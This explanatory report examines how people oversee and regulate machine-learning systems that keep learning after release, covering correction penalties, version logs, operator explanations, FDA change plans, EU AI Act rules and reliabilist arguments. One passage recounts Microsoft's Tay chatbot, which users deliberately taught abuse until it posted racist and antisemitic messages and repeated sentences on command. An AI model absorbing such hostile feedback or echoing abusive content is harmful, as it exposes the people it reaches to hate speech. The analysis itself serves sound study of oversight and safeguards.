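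| Weight on income | Weight on stamp | Old borrower who repaid | Penalty per case, before λ₁ | New applicant with high income, no stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

The old files can't separate these models, but a loan officer who marks the stamp as irrelevant can. The penalty then favours the bottom row, the only one that treats new applicants sensibly. (Here the lender could simply delete the stamp column. The method is more useful for images, where the misleading part may be somewhere else each time.)

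Developers normally tune settings like λ₁ on held-out data, but that is unreliable here because the held-out files have the same stamps. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the terms for right answers and right reasons are of similar size. At much higher values, the term for right reasons outweighs the one for right answers, and the model ends up guessing.

### Leaves and gel

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy seemed too good. Heat maps of the image areas it relied on showed that it recognised infected samples by the nutrient gel around the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected.

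A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for the network's predictions. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a version of the penalty. All their images contained the misleading gel, so they also tested the original and retrained networks after replacing the background with average values.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
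|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two possible answers, 50% is no better than guessing. A reviewer who saw only the top row would have rejected the better model.

The physiologist's mark also gives a reason for the update that anyone can understand, which is that the network was using the gel and shouldn't have been. The mark doesn't show what the network would use instead, so Schramowski and colleagues had to explain the new version, which turned out to focus on the leaf and often on the disease spots. The correction only partly worked on a second network, trained on ordinary colour images, which they could not get to ignore the background completely.

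Schramowski and colleagues say the method assumes that the explanation correctly describes the model and that the expert is right. They add that even scientists don't always know the right reasons. For such cases, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for relying on what the earlier ones relied on, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose between models that are about equally accurate for different reasons.

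The method also takes people's time. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests on artificial images, switching a network from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if marked examples appeared in every training step. For an adaptive system, the marks have to stay in the training data. If next year's refit omits them, the network may start relying on the gel again.

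In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's corrections depend on when they see the model's mistakes. Across two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and the order of the mistakes had only small and inconsistent effects on them, even when participants believed the model had been updated halfway through. But finding a face takes no expertise, and the model was fictitious, so nobody saw a correction take effect.

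### Deciding which version goes live

Approval means little if the reviewer sees only an accuracy figure. She learns more if the lender runs the old and new versions on the same applications, with the old version still making the decisions and the new version's answers only recorded. If the lender does this with 400 applications, spread evenly over the forty combinations of income and tenure, versions 1 and 2 disagree on about 100. Version 2 refuses about 90 applicants whom version 1 approves, all of them with low incomes and long tenures. The reviewer can ask the data team why before any applicant receives a different answer.

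In a staged release, the new version next decides a small share of real cases, perhaps 5%, then 25% and finally all of them, with a check at each stage. This limits the damage from faults that appear only in live use. It also lets the lender keep collecting evidence about the disputed applicants. Version 2 refuses them, so if it decided every case immediately, the lender would never find out whether they would have repaid. While version 1 still decides some applications, a few of these people get loans, and their repayment records show which version was right, though this may take years. In the meantime, two identical applicants can get different answers on the same day, which is the synchronic variation that Hatherley and Sparrow describe.

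The lender also needs a rule for when to retrain. Common triggers are a date, a number of new cases, a drop in accuracy, a shift in the inputs and a complaint. The reviewer can see from the trigger why the model was retrained, but not whether it needed to change. For example, an alarm for shifts in the inputs would go off even for harmless virtual drift, such as the arrival of the university students. It therefore makes sense to let an alarm start the training automatically but have a person decide whether to release the new version.

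A version log records these steps in one place. *Self explanation in adaptive systems* argues that a self-adaptive system should keep a trace of its past adaptations and be able to reproduce it in a meaningful form. For a learned model, a useful entry would contain the model itself, its training data, the order of the examples, the cut-off, the trigger, the side-by-side results, and the approver's name and reasons.

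Keeping the data and their order lets the lender test what caused a change by retraining the model, which comparing finished models cannot replace. If the lender suspects that a clerk's mislabelled loans caused version 2's refusals, it can repeat the training without that batch and keep everything else the same. If the refusals disappear, the batch was responsible, and if they remain, the layoffs become a more likely explanation. This test comes closer than any method so far to explaining why the data led the model to change.

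Rollback can also help identify the cause of a problem. If complaints stop when version 1 returns, version 2 probably caused them, and if they continue, the cause is probably elsewhere. But the old model may not fit current conditions. After the layoffs, version 1 would approve people who now default. Rollback also doesn't help applicants whom version 2 has already refused, unless the lender uses the log to find them and reconsider their applications.

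### When to call the operator

Engineers have studied the on-the-loop role mainly in self-adaptive software, which adjusts its own operation while it runs, for instance by adding servers when traffic rises. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, divides such software into a managed system that does the work and a managing system that monitors and adjusts it. The managing system doesn't have to learn, but its operators, like those of learning systems, have to judge whether the software should change its behaviour.

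Constant human involvement is impractical. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation (2022)* reports that practitioners want people "on the loop", supervising the system, because people who take part in every adaptation become a bottleneck. *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* says that the software should decide case by case whether to involve an operator, based on the operator's training, attention and ability, which can vary even for the same person.

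Explanations have drawbacks too. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each possible explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, which include delay and the chance that the operator will judge badly. A program then calculates whether explaining would improve the expected result. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic.

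Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong decision about the website does 100 units of harm and each minute of delay does 5. An explanation takes three minutes to read and raises the operator's chance of deciding correctly from 70% to 90%. It prevents an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm, while the delay causes 3 × 5 = 15, so it is worth giving. If heavier traffic raises the harm from delay to 10 units a minute, the delay causes 30 units and the program should skip the explanation. Operators would then get the least explanation in the most urgent situations. Slow methods of computing explanations, such as the searches that Gajcin and colleagues tested, add to the delay.

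The content of an explanation also matters. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) presents a program that explains a robot's route by comparing it with an alternative. The chosen route takes five minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions. The alternative would take four minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and more disturbance to people in private offices, and the robot's priorities don't justify that exchange. In a study with 99 participants, each person was given a set of priorities and judged whether the robot's route was the best one for those priorities. The robot's own priorities, which participants couldn't see, sometimes differed from theirs. People who got the comparison were 3.8 times as likely to judge correctly (presumably an odds ratio, since it comes from a logistic regression). Those who saw only the route tended to agree with the robot, whether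 or not the route suited their priorities.

The comparison explains one plan under one set of priorities. If an update made the robot give more weight to speed, an operator could see this by comparing explanations from before and after, provided someone had kept the old ones. There is also little practical experience with systems that explain their own behaviour. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of such systems and found that most approaches were still conceptual and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

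### Too many versions to approve

Nobody can approve every version of a model that learns from each case. The electricity market in New South Wales produced one record every half hour, which is slow for a data stream, but a model that learns from each record still goes through 48 versions a day. Spending ten minutes reviewing each version would take eight hours a day, with a review due every half hour, day and night. A fraud detector that learned from ten card payments a second would produce 36,000 versions an hour.

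The electricity company could let a copy of the model learn from every record and release a snapshot once a week after review. This would cut approvals from 17,520 a year to 52, but it would also lose much of the benefit of continuous learning, because the live model may be more than a week out of date when prices start to behave differently. People could instead approve the learning procedure and its limits in advance, and some regulators have formalized this approach as a planned-change file. But then no one has approved the particular version that refused the applicant, or can tell her why the lender wanted that version.

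The value of a weekly approval also depends on whether the reviewer notices what they should. A later section covers experiments on this question.

### Learning from bad teachers

Human feedback can also make a system worse. Read and Žliobaitė cite as a warning Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in March 2016 that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Some users set out to teach it abuse, and it was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and apologised for overlooking this kind of attack. Learning wasn't Tay's only weakness, since it would also repeat a sentence when told to.

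Tay had people in the loop all along, but they were the wrong people: users, whose lessons could shape its posts without staff first approving an update. Supporters of human control can fairly reply that they would have required that approval. Microsoft could have collected the conversations, trained a new version on them and had staff test it before release. But Tay would then have learned much more slowly, and its ability to learn from conversation was part of its appeal.

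Well-meaning experts can do harm that is harder to notice. Suppose that, before the layoffs, a loan officer believes tenure has nothing to do with repayment and marks it as irrelevant in every case. The penalty works the same way whether a mark is right or wrong. Repayment still follows version 1, so a model that used both inputs could be right every time, while the best rule that uses income alone, approving everyone with an income of at least 2, gets eight of the forty combinations wrong. A reviewer who ran the two versions side by side would see the changed decisions, but would find an expert's correction recorded in the log as the reason for them.

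One safeguard against bad feedback is skeptical learning, described in *Talking Back (2025)*, in which the program compares each new label with the user's earlier ones. If she has given two very similar cases different labels, it asks her to reconsider, and she can change either label or keep both. The paper suggests letting her give a reason, such as one applicant's much higher income. That reason could go into the version log. The check catches slips and changes of mind, but it would not catch an officer who marks tenure as irrelevant every time, or a crowd of users who all teach the same abuse.

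## Legal control of systems that change after release

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, and a manufacturer that changes it significantly has to apply again. If a model needs regular retraining, the manufacturer must either apply repeatedly or let the model go out of date. American and European lawmakers have therefore adopted much the same approach that Jenkins and colleagues recommend for continuous learning, which is to check the updating procedure instead of every version. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and changes that stay within the description need no new approval.

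### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs new permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA described the three parts a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and kept them in the current version, issued in August 2025.

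Suppose a company sells software that reads brain scans and recommends whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and the performance they should achieve | Retrain the model to read scans from two new makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release only if the model finds at least 90% of blocked arteries on old and new scanners alike |
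| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol limits the risks | Learning the new scanners could make the model worse on the old ones, so the test covers both |

If the retrained model finds only 88% of blocked arteries, the company deviates from the plan by releasing it. The FDA warns that a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a deviation.

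Under one common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan for changes, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version from before any changes made under that plan. It can use a changed version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

The guidance covers devices that update themselves as well as those that people retrain. In a device that updates itself, software would have to run the protocol's tests before each change took effect, and frequent testing raises the chance that a worse model will pass by luck. Suppose a slightly worse model has a 5% chance of passing, and the software tries 50 such models, each on fresh test cases. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A protocol strict enough for yearly retraining may therefore be much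 too lenient if the device retrains daily.

### What the device's users learn

The FDA recommends that the labelling, including the instructions for use, state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should add to the labelling a description of each one, the supporting data, the device's current performance and how users will be told about changes. The device's public summary should cover the planned changes, the tests, the performance each change must reach and how users will be told. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets.

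Most of this is advice, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation. But the 2022 law allows the agency to require labelling that users need for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

A manufacturer could follow all these recommendations without telling a doctor which patients would now get a different answer. For example, it could report that the stroke program now works with two more makes of scanner and detects 93% of blocked arteries, up from 91%. The doctor would still not know that the program had begun to recommend transfer for many elderly patients when it previously would not have.

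Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Under the guidance, manufacturers handle smaller changes through their own quality systems and must document them internally. Even a small change to the model can reverse its answer for a patient near the cut-off.

### European law on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of product. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition includes systems that keep learning. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and evaluating what pupils have learned. Evaluating pupils counts even when the purpose is only to steer their learning, so some tutoring programs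 may be high-risk. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a lender could not avoid the label by having a loan officer sign each decision.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current user simply goes on using the system. Under Article 3(23), a change counts as substantial in either of two cases:

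- The provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The system would need a new assessment if the lender began using its credit score to screen job applicants, because its purpose would change even though the formula stayed the same. Refitting the formula for lending would not change the purpose, so whether the system needed a new assessment would depend on the first test.

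An exception applies to systems that continue to learn. Under *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the time of the conformity assessment. The provider must also describe them in the technical documentation. The lender might declare that it will refit its two weights every quarter, keep accuracy above a stated level and keep the approval rate within ten percentage points of its original value. Version 2 would break the last limit because it cuts approvals from 70% to 50% across the forty equally common combinations of income and tenure. The lender would then have to work out whether this unplanned change affects compliance.

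This resembles the American plan, but the FDA examines a device maker's plan before authorising it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. A lender therefore assesses its own plan, including how much change it allows, although the authorities can investigate later.

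Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after the assessment to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs shape the data the system later learns from. For example, a tutoring program might give easy exercises to pupils it rates as weak. Its logs would then contain few attempts by those pupils at hard exercises, so a refit would have little evidence that the program had underrated them. The program's publisher could reduce this risk by occasionally giving every pupil a hard exercise.

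Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article has no separate requirement to compare versions, so a loan officer who has learned where version 1 tends to go wrong may not know where version 2 does.

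Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies. They must follow a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. One reason given in the amending regulation is flexibility for providers.

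### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that rely on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

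The refused applicant could probably expect to hear that a model scored her application and why her score fell short, but the wording of the right does not clearly entitle her to learn that the previous version would have approved her. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If so, there is a good case for telling her about the update. If she knew that the lender would have approved her application last month, she would have reason to ask what had changed, which might reveal an error such as the clerk's mislabelled loans.

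The right is likely to have a limited effect, according to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. It covers only high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already contains an equivalent right for automated decisions.

### What applies in December 2026

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the date when most of the AI Act began to apply. But they postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

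| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 15 (human oversight, feedback loops) | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 43(4) (new assessment after a substantial modification) | Not postponed, but the requirements to assess against are |
| Article 72 (monitoring) | Not postponed, with guidance due by September 2027 |
| Article 86 (explanation) | In application since 2 August 2026 |

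The right to an explanation in the last row may be weaker than it looks. The right itself was not postponed, because it is in Chapter IX, as the Commission's AI Act Service Desk shows, and the delay covers only parts of Chapter III. But those parts include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. Article 111(2) also contains a transitional rule: if a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers its providers and users only if the system's design changes significantly after that. A lender could plausibly argue from this wording that it is exempt from Article 86 too, so an applicant refused a loan today may have to rely on data protection law.

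The transitional rule is especially hard to apply to systems that learn. According to the amending regulation, older systems keep their exemption as long as their design stays unchanged. A fixed formula clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model whose weights change every night does. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the exception for planned learning would seem to apply. But that exception depends on what the provider declared at the first conformity assessment, and an older system may never have been assessed.

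The rule also gives lenders a reason to avoid improvements. Replacing an opaque model with a short rule list is surely a significant change in design, so a lender that did this in 2028 would bring its system under the full Act, while a competitor that kept its opaque model could remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

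### Changes that are lawful but confusing

An update can stay within the changes the provider declared and still confuse the people who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with a program that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or continue monitoring. Doctors have no time to study the model during a stroke, so they rely on what they have learned about how it usually behaves.

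After eight months, new software in the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its cut-off. Overall performance improves a little and stays within the approved range, but the program now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and more borderline cases get a different recommendation. Four days later, a junior doctor who has not heard about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its limits and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff at installation, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

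If everyone were told about every update, busy people would soon ignore the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore build, in three steps, a rule for deciding which updates are worth reporting.

1. The provider draws up a profile of measurable properties that together define correct functioning, such as accuracy, resistance to shifts in the data and the effectiveness of human oversight. Each property has a fixed method of measurement.
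2. A function sorts the measurements into a small number of levels. An update that moves the system to a different level leads to an investigation, a rollback or a new assessment.
3. If the level stays the same, the provider measures how far the profile has moved since release and tells users when the distance passes a threshold ε.

With m₁ to mₙ for the measured properties, t₀ for the time of release and t for the time of the update, a simple version of the third step is to inform users if

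|m₁(t) − m₁(t₀)| + … + |mₙ(t) − mₙ(t₀)| > ε.

Their toy example has only one property, accuracy, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. Accuracy above 0.9 puts the system at level 3, accuracy between the boundaries at level 2, and anything lower at level 1. Suppose accuracy is 0.95 at release and the provider sets ε at 0.02. Four possible updates would then have these results:

| Accuracy after the update | Level | Distance from release | Result |
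|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 3 | 0.01 | No notice |
| 0.92 | 3 | 0.03 | Notice to users |
| 0.98 | 3 | 0.03 | Notice to users, although the model has improved |
| 0.89 | 2 | 0.06 | Investigation, rollback or new assessment |

The notice about the improved model makes sense because a doctor who has learned to double-check a certain kind of recommendation may no longer need to.

Ferrario and Hatherley prefer distinct levels to a smooth scale, where small fluctuations near a boundary could keep changing the verdict. But levels have this problem too. If a model's true accuracy is 0.91 and the provider checks it each month on 400 new cases, it will score below a boundary of 0.9 about one month in five by chance. The provider could reduce these false alarms by testing on more cases or requiring two low scores in a row.

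### What to measure, and who decides

The rule can detect changes only in properties someone chose to measure. Suppose version 1 of the lender's model was right about every applicant before the layoffs, and version 2 is right about every applicant after them. If the profile contains only accuracy, the distance between the versions is zero and no notice is sent, although a quarter of the combinations get a different decision. Adding the overall approval rate raises the distance to 0.20. Also adding the approval rate for people with an income of 2, which falls from 60% to zero, raises it to 0.80.

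The stroke example shows the same weakness. Overall performance barely moves, so the update would cross a strict threshold only if the profile already tracked something like transfers of elderly patients. Adding the expected disagreement Δ between the two versions to the profile would remove the need to guess which patients an update will affect.

Measuring every change against the released version causes a different problem. Once the profile has moved more than ε from that version, each later update triggers another notice, even if it changes almost nothing. In Ferrario and Hatherley's illustration of five updates, the last three all require a notice. It would be better to measure from the version users were last told about, as Muschalik and colleagues' method does by making the current model the new reference after each report. Small changes would still add up until they warranted a notice.

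The formula has one threshold for the whole system, but Ferrario and Hatherley adapt the content of the notice to its reader. The doctor sees a short banner in the program, which says that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before and links to a comparison. Managers responsible for oversight get a structured summary, and auditors get the full record with the test results. The hospital confirms that it has received the notice, so that a later inquiry can establish who knew what. Each group could also have its own threshold, low for auditors, who want to see nearly everything, and higher for doctors.

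Ferrario and Hatherley maintain that no single method can determine the right measures and thresholds, and they don't prescribe who should set them. They argue that providers should justify their choices case by case and document them. A provider that decides an update is too small to report takes responsibility for that decision, and others can review it later.

That gives the provider a lot of discretion, although it has the most to lose from a notice. Each notice may bring questions, complaints or a request for the old version, and the provider can avoid many notices by choosing a large ε or a short profile. A later review helps only if somebody carries it out, and it comes too late for a patient who has already been harmed. The provider has to supply the measurements because it has both versions, but someone else can decide which differences matter. Before the first update, a hospital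 could show its doctors pairs of old and new recommendations for past patients and ask which changes they would have wanted to know about. It could then set the threshold for notifying doctors low enough to catch those changes and write it into the contract with the provider.

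## The case for testing without explanation

Under the invented plan for changes to the stroke program, the company could release its retrained model once the model found at least 90% of blocked arteries. Nobody had to explain how it found them. Some philosophers and medical researchers think this is the right way to judge an opaque system. In their view, requiring explanations adds little safety and may reduce accuracy.

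### Reliability as grounds for belief

The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) worked out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They argue that a scientist's belief in a simulation's result is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true results and she believes the result because that process produced it. So on their account she doesn't need to check the simulation's steps, which may be too many for anyone to go through.

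They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too. This holds only if the machine stays the same, and an adaptive system may change between uses.

Goldman's general theory doesn't require the coffee drinker to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect scientists to give reasons, and they discuss four sources. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, see whether differently built models agree, look at how similar techniques have performed, and ask experts. According to Durán and Formanek, expert judgement is rather weak evidence by itself, while checks against mathematics and measurements are stronger. Each check also needs its own support.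 For example, researchers can't trust a simulation that relies on random numbers if its random number generator is faulty.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors are justified in believing its results. They also apply the demand for transparency to explainers. An outside explainer is another program, and a doctor who looks at its heat map usually has no more insight into the explainer than into the model. Her reason for believing the explainer would presumably be that someone had tested it, and they could have tested the model instead. This is a good argument against complicated explainers, but it has much less force against a short rule list, which needs no explainer.

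Reliability in this sense takmore than a high score. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained on over 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which is evidence against its having just memorised the photographs. Durán still rejects the network as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge links it to the distance between a person's eyes. A reliabilist can therefore reject a model without examining its internal workings, but only by knowing what goes into it and what its outputs are supposed to mean.

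### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Alex London defends testing by pointing to drugs that doctors use because they help. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London's stronger point is that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. The theory behind high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for late-stage breast cancer was also plausible but false. Researchers usually have some explanation for why a drug should work, yet roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. London concludes that regulators should allow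 an AI system only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Developers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, before releasing it, and its accuracy should be reassessed afterwards as clinical conditions change.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the comparison is misguided. Medicine already requires more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because it can fail in ways that someone must control. They also see no need to choose between explanations and trials. Developers can use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial, which matters because trials are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful.

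The comparison with drugs is weaker still for adaptive systems, because they keep changing after they are tested. An aspirin tablet contains the same active molecule as the tablets in the old trials, so the old evidence still applies. A drug may stop working as patients or bacteria become resistant, much as a fixed model may fail when conditions change, but the drug itself stays the same. Applied strictly, London's argument would require either a new trial for each version of an adaptive system or good evidence about the process that produces the versions.

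### What explanations promise in health care

Ghassemi and colleagues make a narrower case against explanations. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not that they can reassure a doctor about an individual patient. The doctor often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, she may assume that the model recognised the same thing there as she did, but the map shows only which parts of the scan the model was sensitive to. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* likewise concludes that current methods cannot give clinicians the reasons behind a prediction for an individual. Hatherley cites Ghassemi and colleagues for the alternative of testing a system rigorously enough that users can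 rely on it without understanding it.

Some evidence supports the complaint. In a 2022 study described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, researchers tested seven popular heat map methods on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays and found them worse than human experts at locating the disease. The result is ambiguous, because a map that misses a lesion may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, as the sugar beet network did with the gel. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the methods' failings.

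Cinà and colleagues answer that the problem mostly affects images, where a single pixel means nothing. Each input in a patient's records has a clear meaning, and a doctor who learns that blood glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense. The lender's inputs also have clear meanings. Ghassemi's argument is therefore a better reason for a hospital to drop heat maps than for the lender to withhold how much income and tenure contributed to a prediction.

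### Predict first, then learn

Developers usually test a fixed model on cases they kept out of its training. If the model keeps changing, the result may not hold for earlier or later versions. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, generally recommend prequential evaluation instead. The model predicts each new case, the program scores the prediction against the true answer, and only then does the model learn from the case. This way, the model is never scored on a case it has already learned from.

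The scores still have to be summarised so that old ones count for less. If a model gets 90% of its first 10,000 cases right, but only 60% of the next 500 after a sudden drift, its accuracy over the whole record is 88.6%, which looks like a slight dip. A sliding window or a running average that gives recent cases more weight will show the fall. Haug and colleagues also propose measuring how far performance drops after a known drift and how long the model takes to regain its earlier level.

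These choices can noticeably affect reported accuracy. Haug and colleagues found that published accuracy figures for the standard Hoeffding tree on the same dataset differed by as much as 13.5 percentage points between papers, which they attribute partly to different ways of testing. A lender that advertises "92% accurate" therefore gives little information unless it also explains how it measured accuracy.

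Drift alarms warn a team that its record may no longer apply, and they need testing too. Suppose a stream contains four known drifts and a detector raises five alarms, three of which each catch a different drift soon after it begins. The detector has caught three of the four drifts, and two of its five alarms are false. Both numbers are needed, because a detector could catch every drift by raising alarms constantly, or avoid false alarms by raising none. The delay before each correct alarm also matters. All these measures require knowing when the drifts happened, which is rarely possible with real data, so researchers mostly use simulated streams.

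### A better average and a worse subgroup

An update can raise overall accuracy while making the model much worse for some people. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but falls from 90% to 70% in a subgroup that makes up 10% of cases. If a is the new accuracy for everyone else, then

0.92 = 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × a,

so a = (0.92 − 0.07) / 0.9 ≈ 0.944.

| | Share of cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
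|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 90% | 94.4% |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | 92% |

Among 1,000 cases, the update adds 40 right answers in the larger group and loses 20 in the smaller one, where the error rate triples. A release rule based only on the bottom row would approve it. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes reduced accuracy for the worst-served subgroup.

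The reliabilist's answer is to test each subgroup, which works if the test includes enough cases from each. A test on 1,000 cases would include about 100 from this subgroup, enough to reveal a 20-point fall in accuracy. A test on 100 cases would include only about ten. Even if the update had not harmed the subgroup, the model would get seven or fewer of those ten right about 7% of the time.

Somebody also has to decide which subgroups to test. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of cases in the larger test, so the test can't cover them all. An explanation could help testers choose. The lender's edited rule list, for example, immediately shows that they should check people with low incomes and long tenures.

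Hatherley bases a more basic objection on subgroups. Computational reliabilism suggests that a doctor who disagrees with a model should defer to whichever of the two is more reliable, but which one is more reliable can depend on which patients are counted. If doctors are right 91% of the time in both groups, the new version is more accurate than they are overall but far less accurate in the subgroup. A reliabilist could reply that the doctor should use the record for the narrowest group that includes her patient and has enough tested cases. That seems sensible, although the theory doesn't specify how many cases are enough.

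Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatment, which had some success in the United States. But in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis.

### Answers that come late or never

Prequential evaluation can't score a prediction until the true answer is known. Haug and colleagues note that a bank may not recognise a fraudulent payment for days or weeks. A lender that makes three-year loans and updates its model every quarter will have released twelve more versions by the time the first version's loans mature.

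The lender could test a new version on old loans, whose outcomes it knows, but this assumes that the old conditions still hold. Version 2 is right about everyone after the layoffs and wrong about a quarter of the earlier cases, so the lender would reject the better model if it tested on earlier loans.

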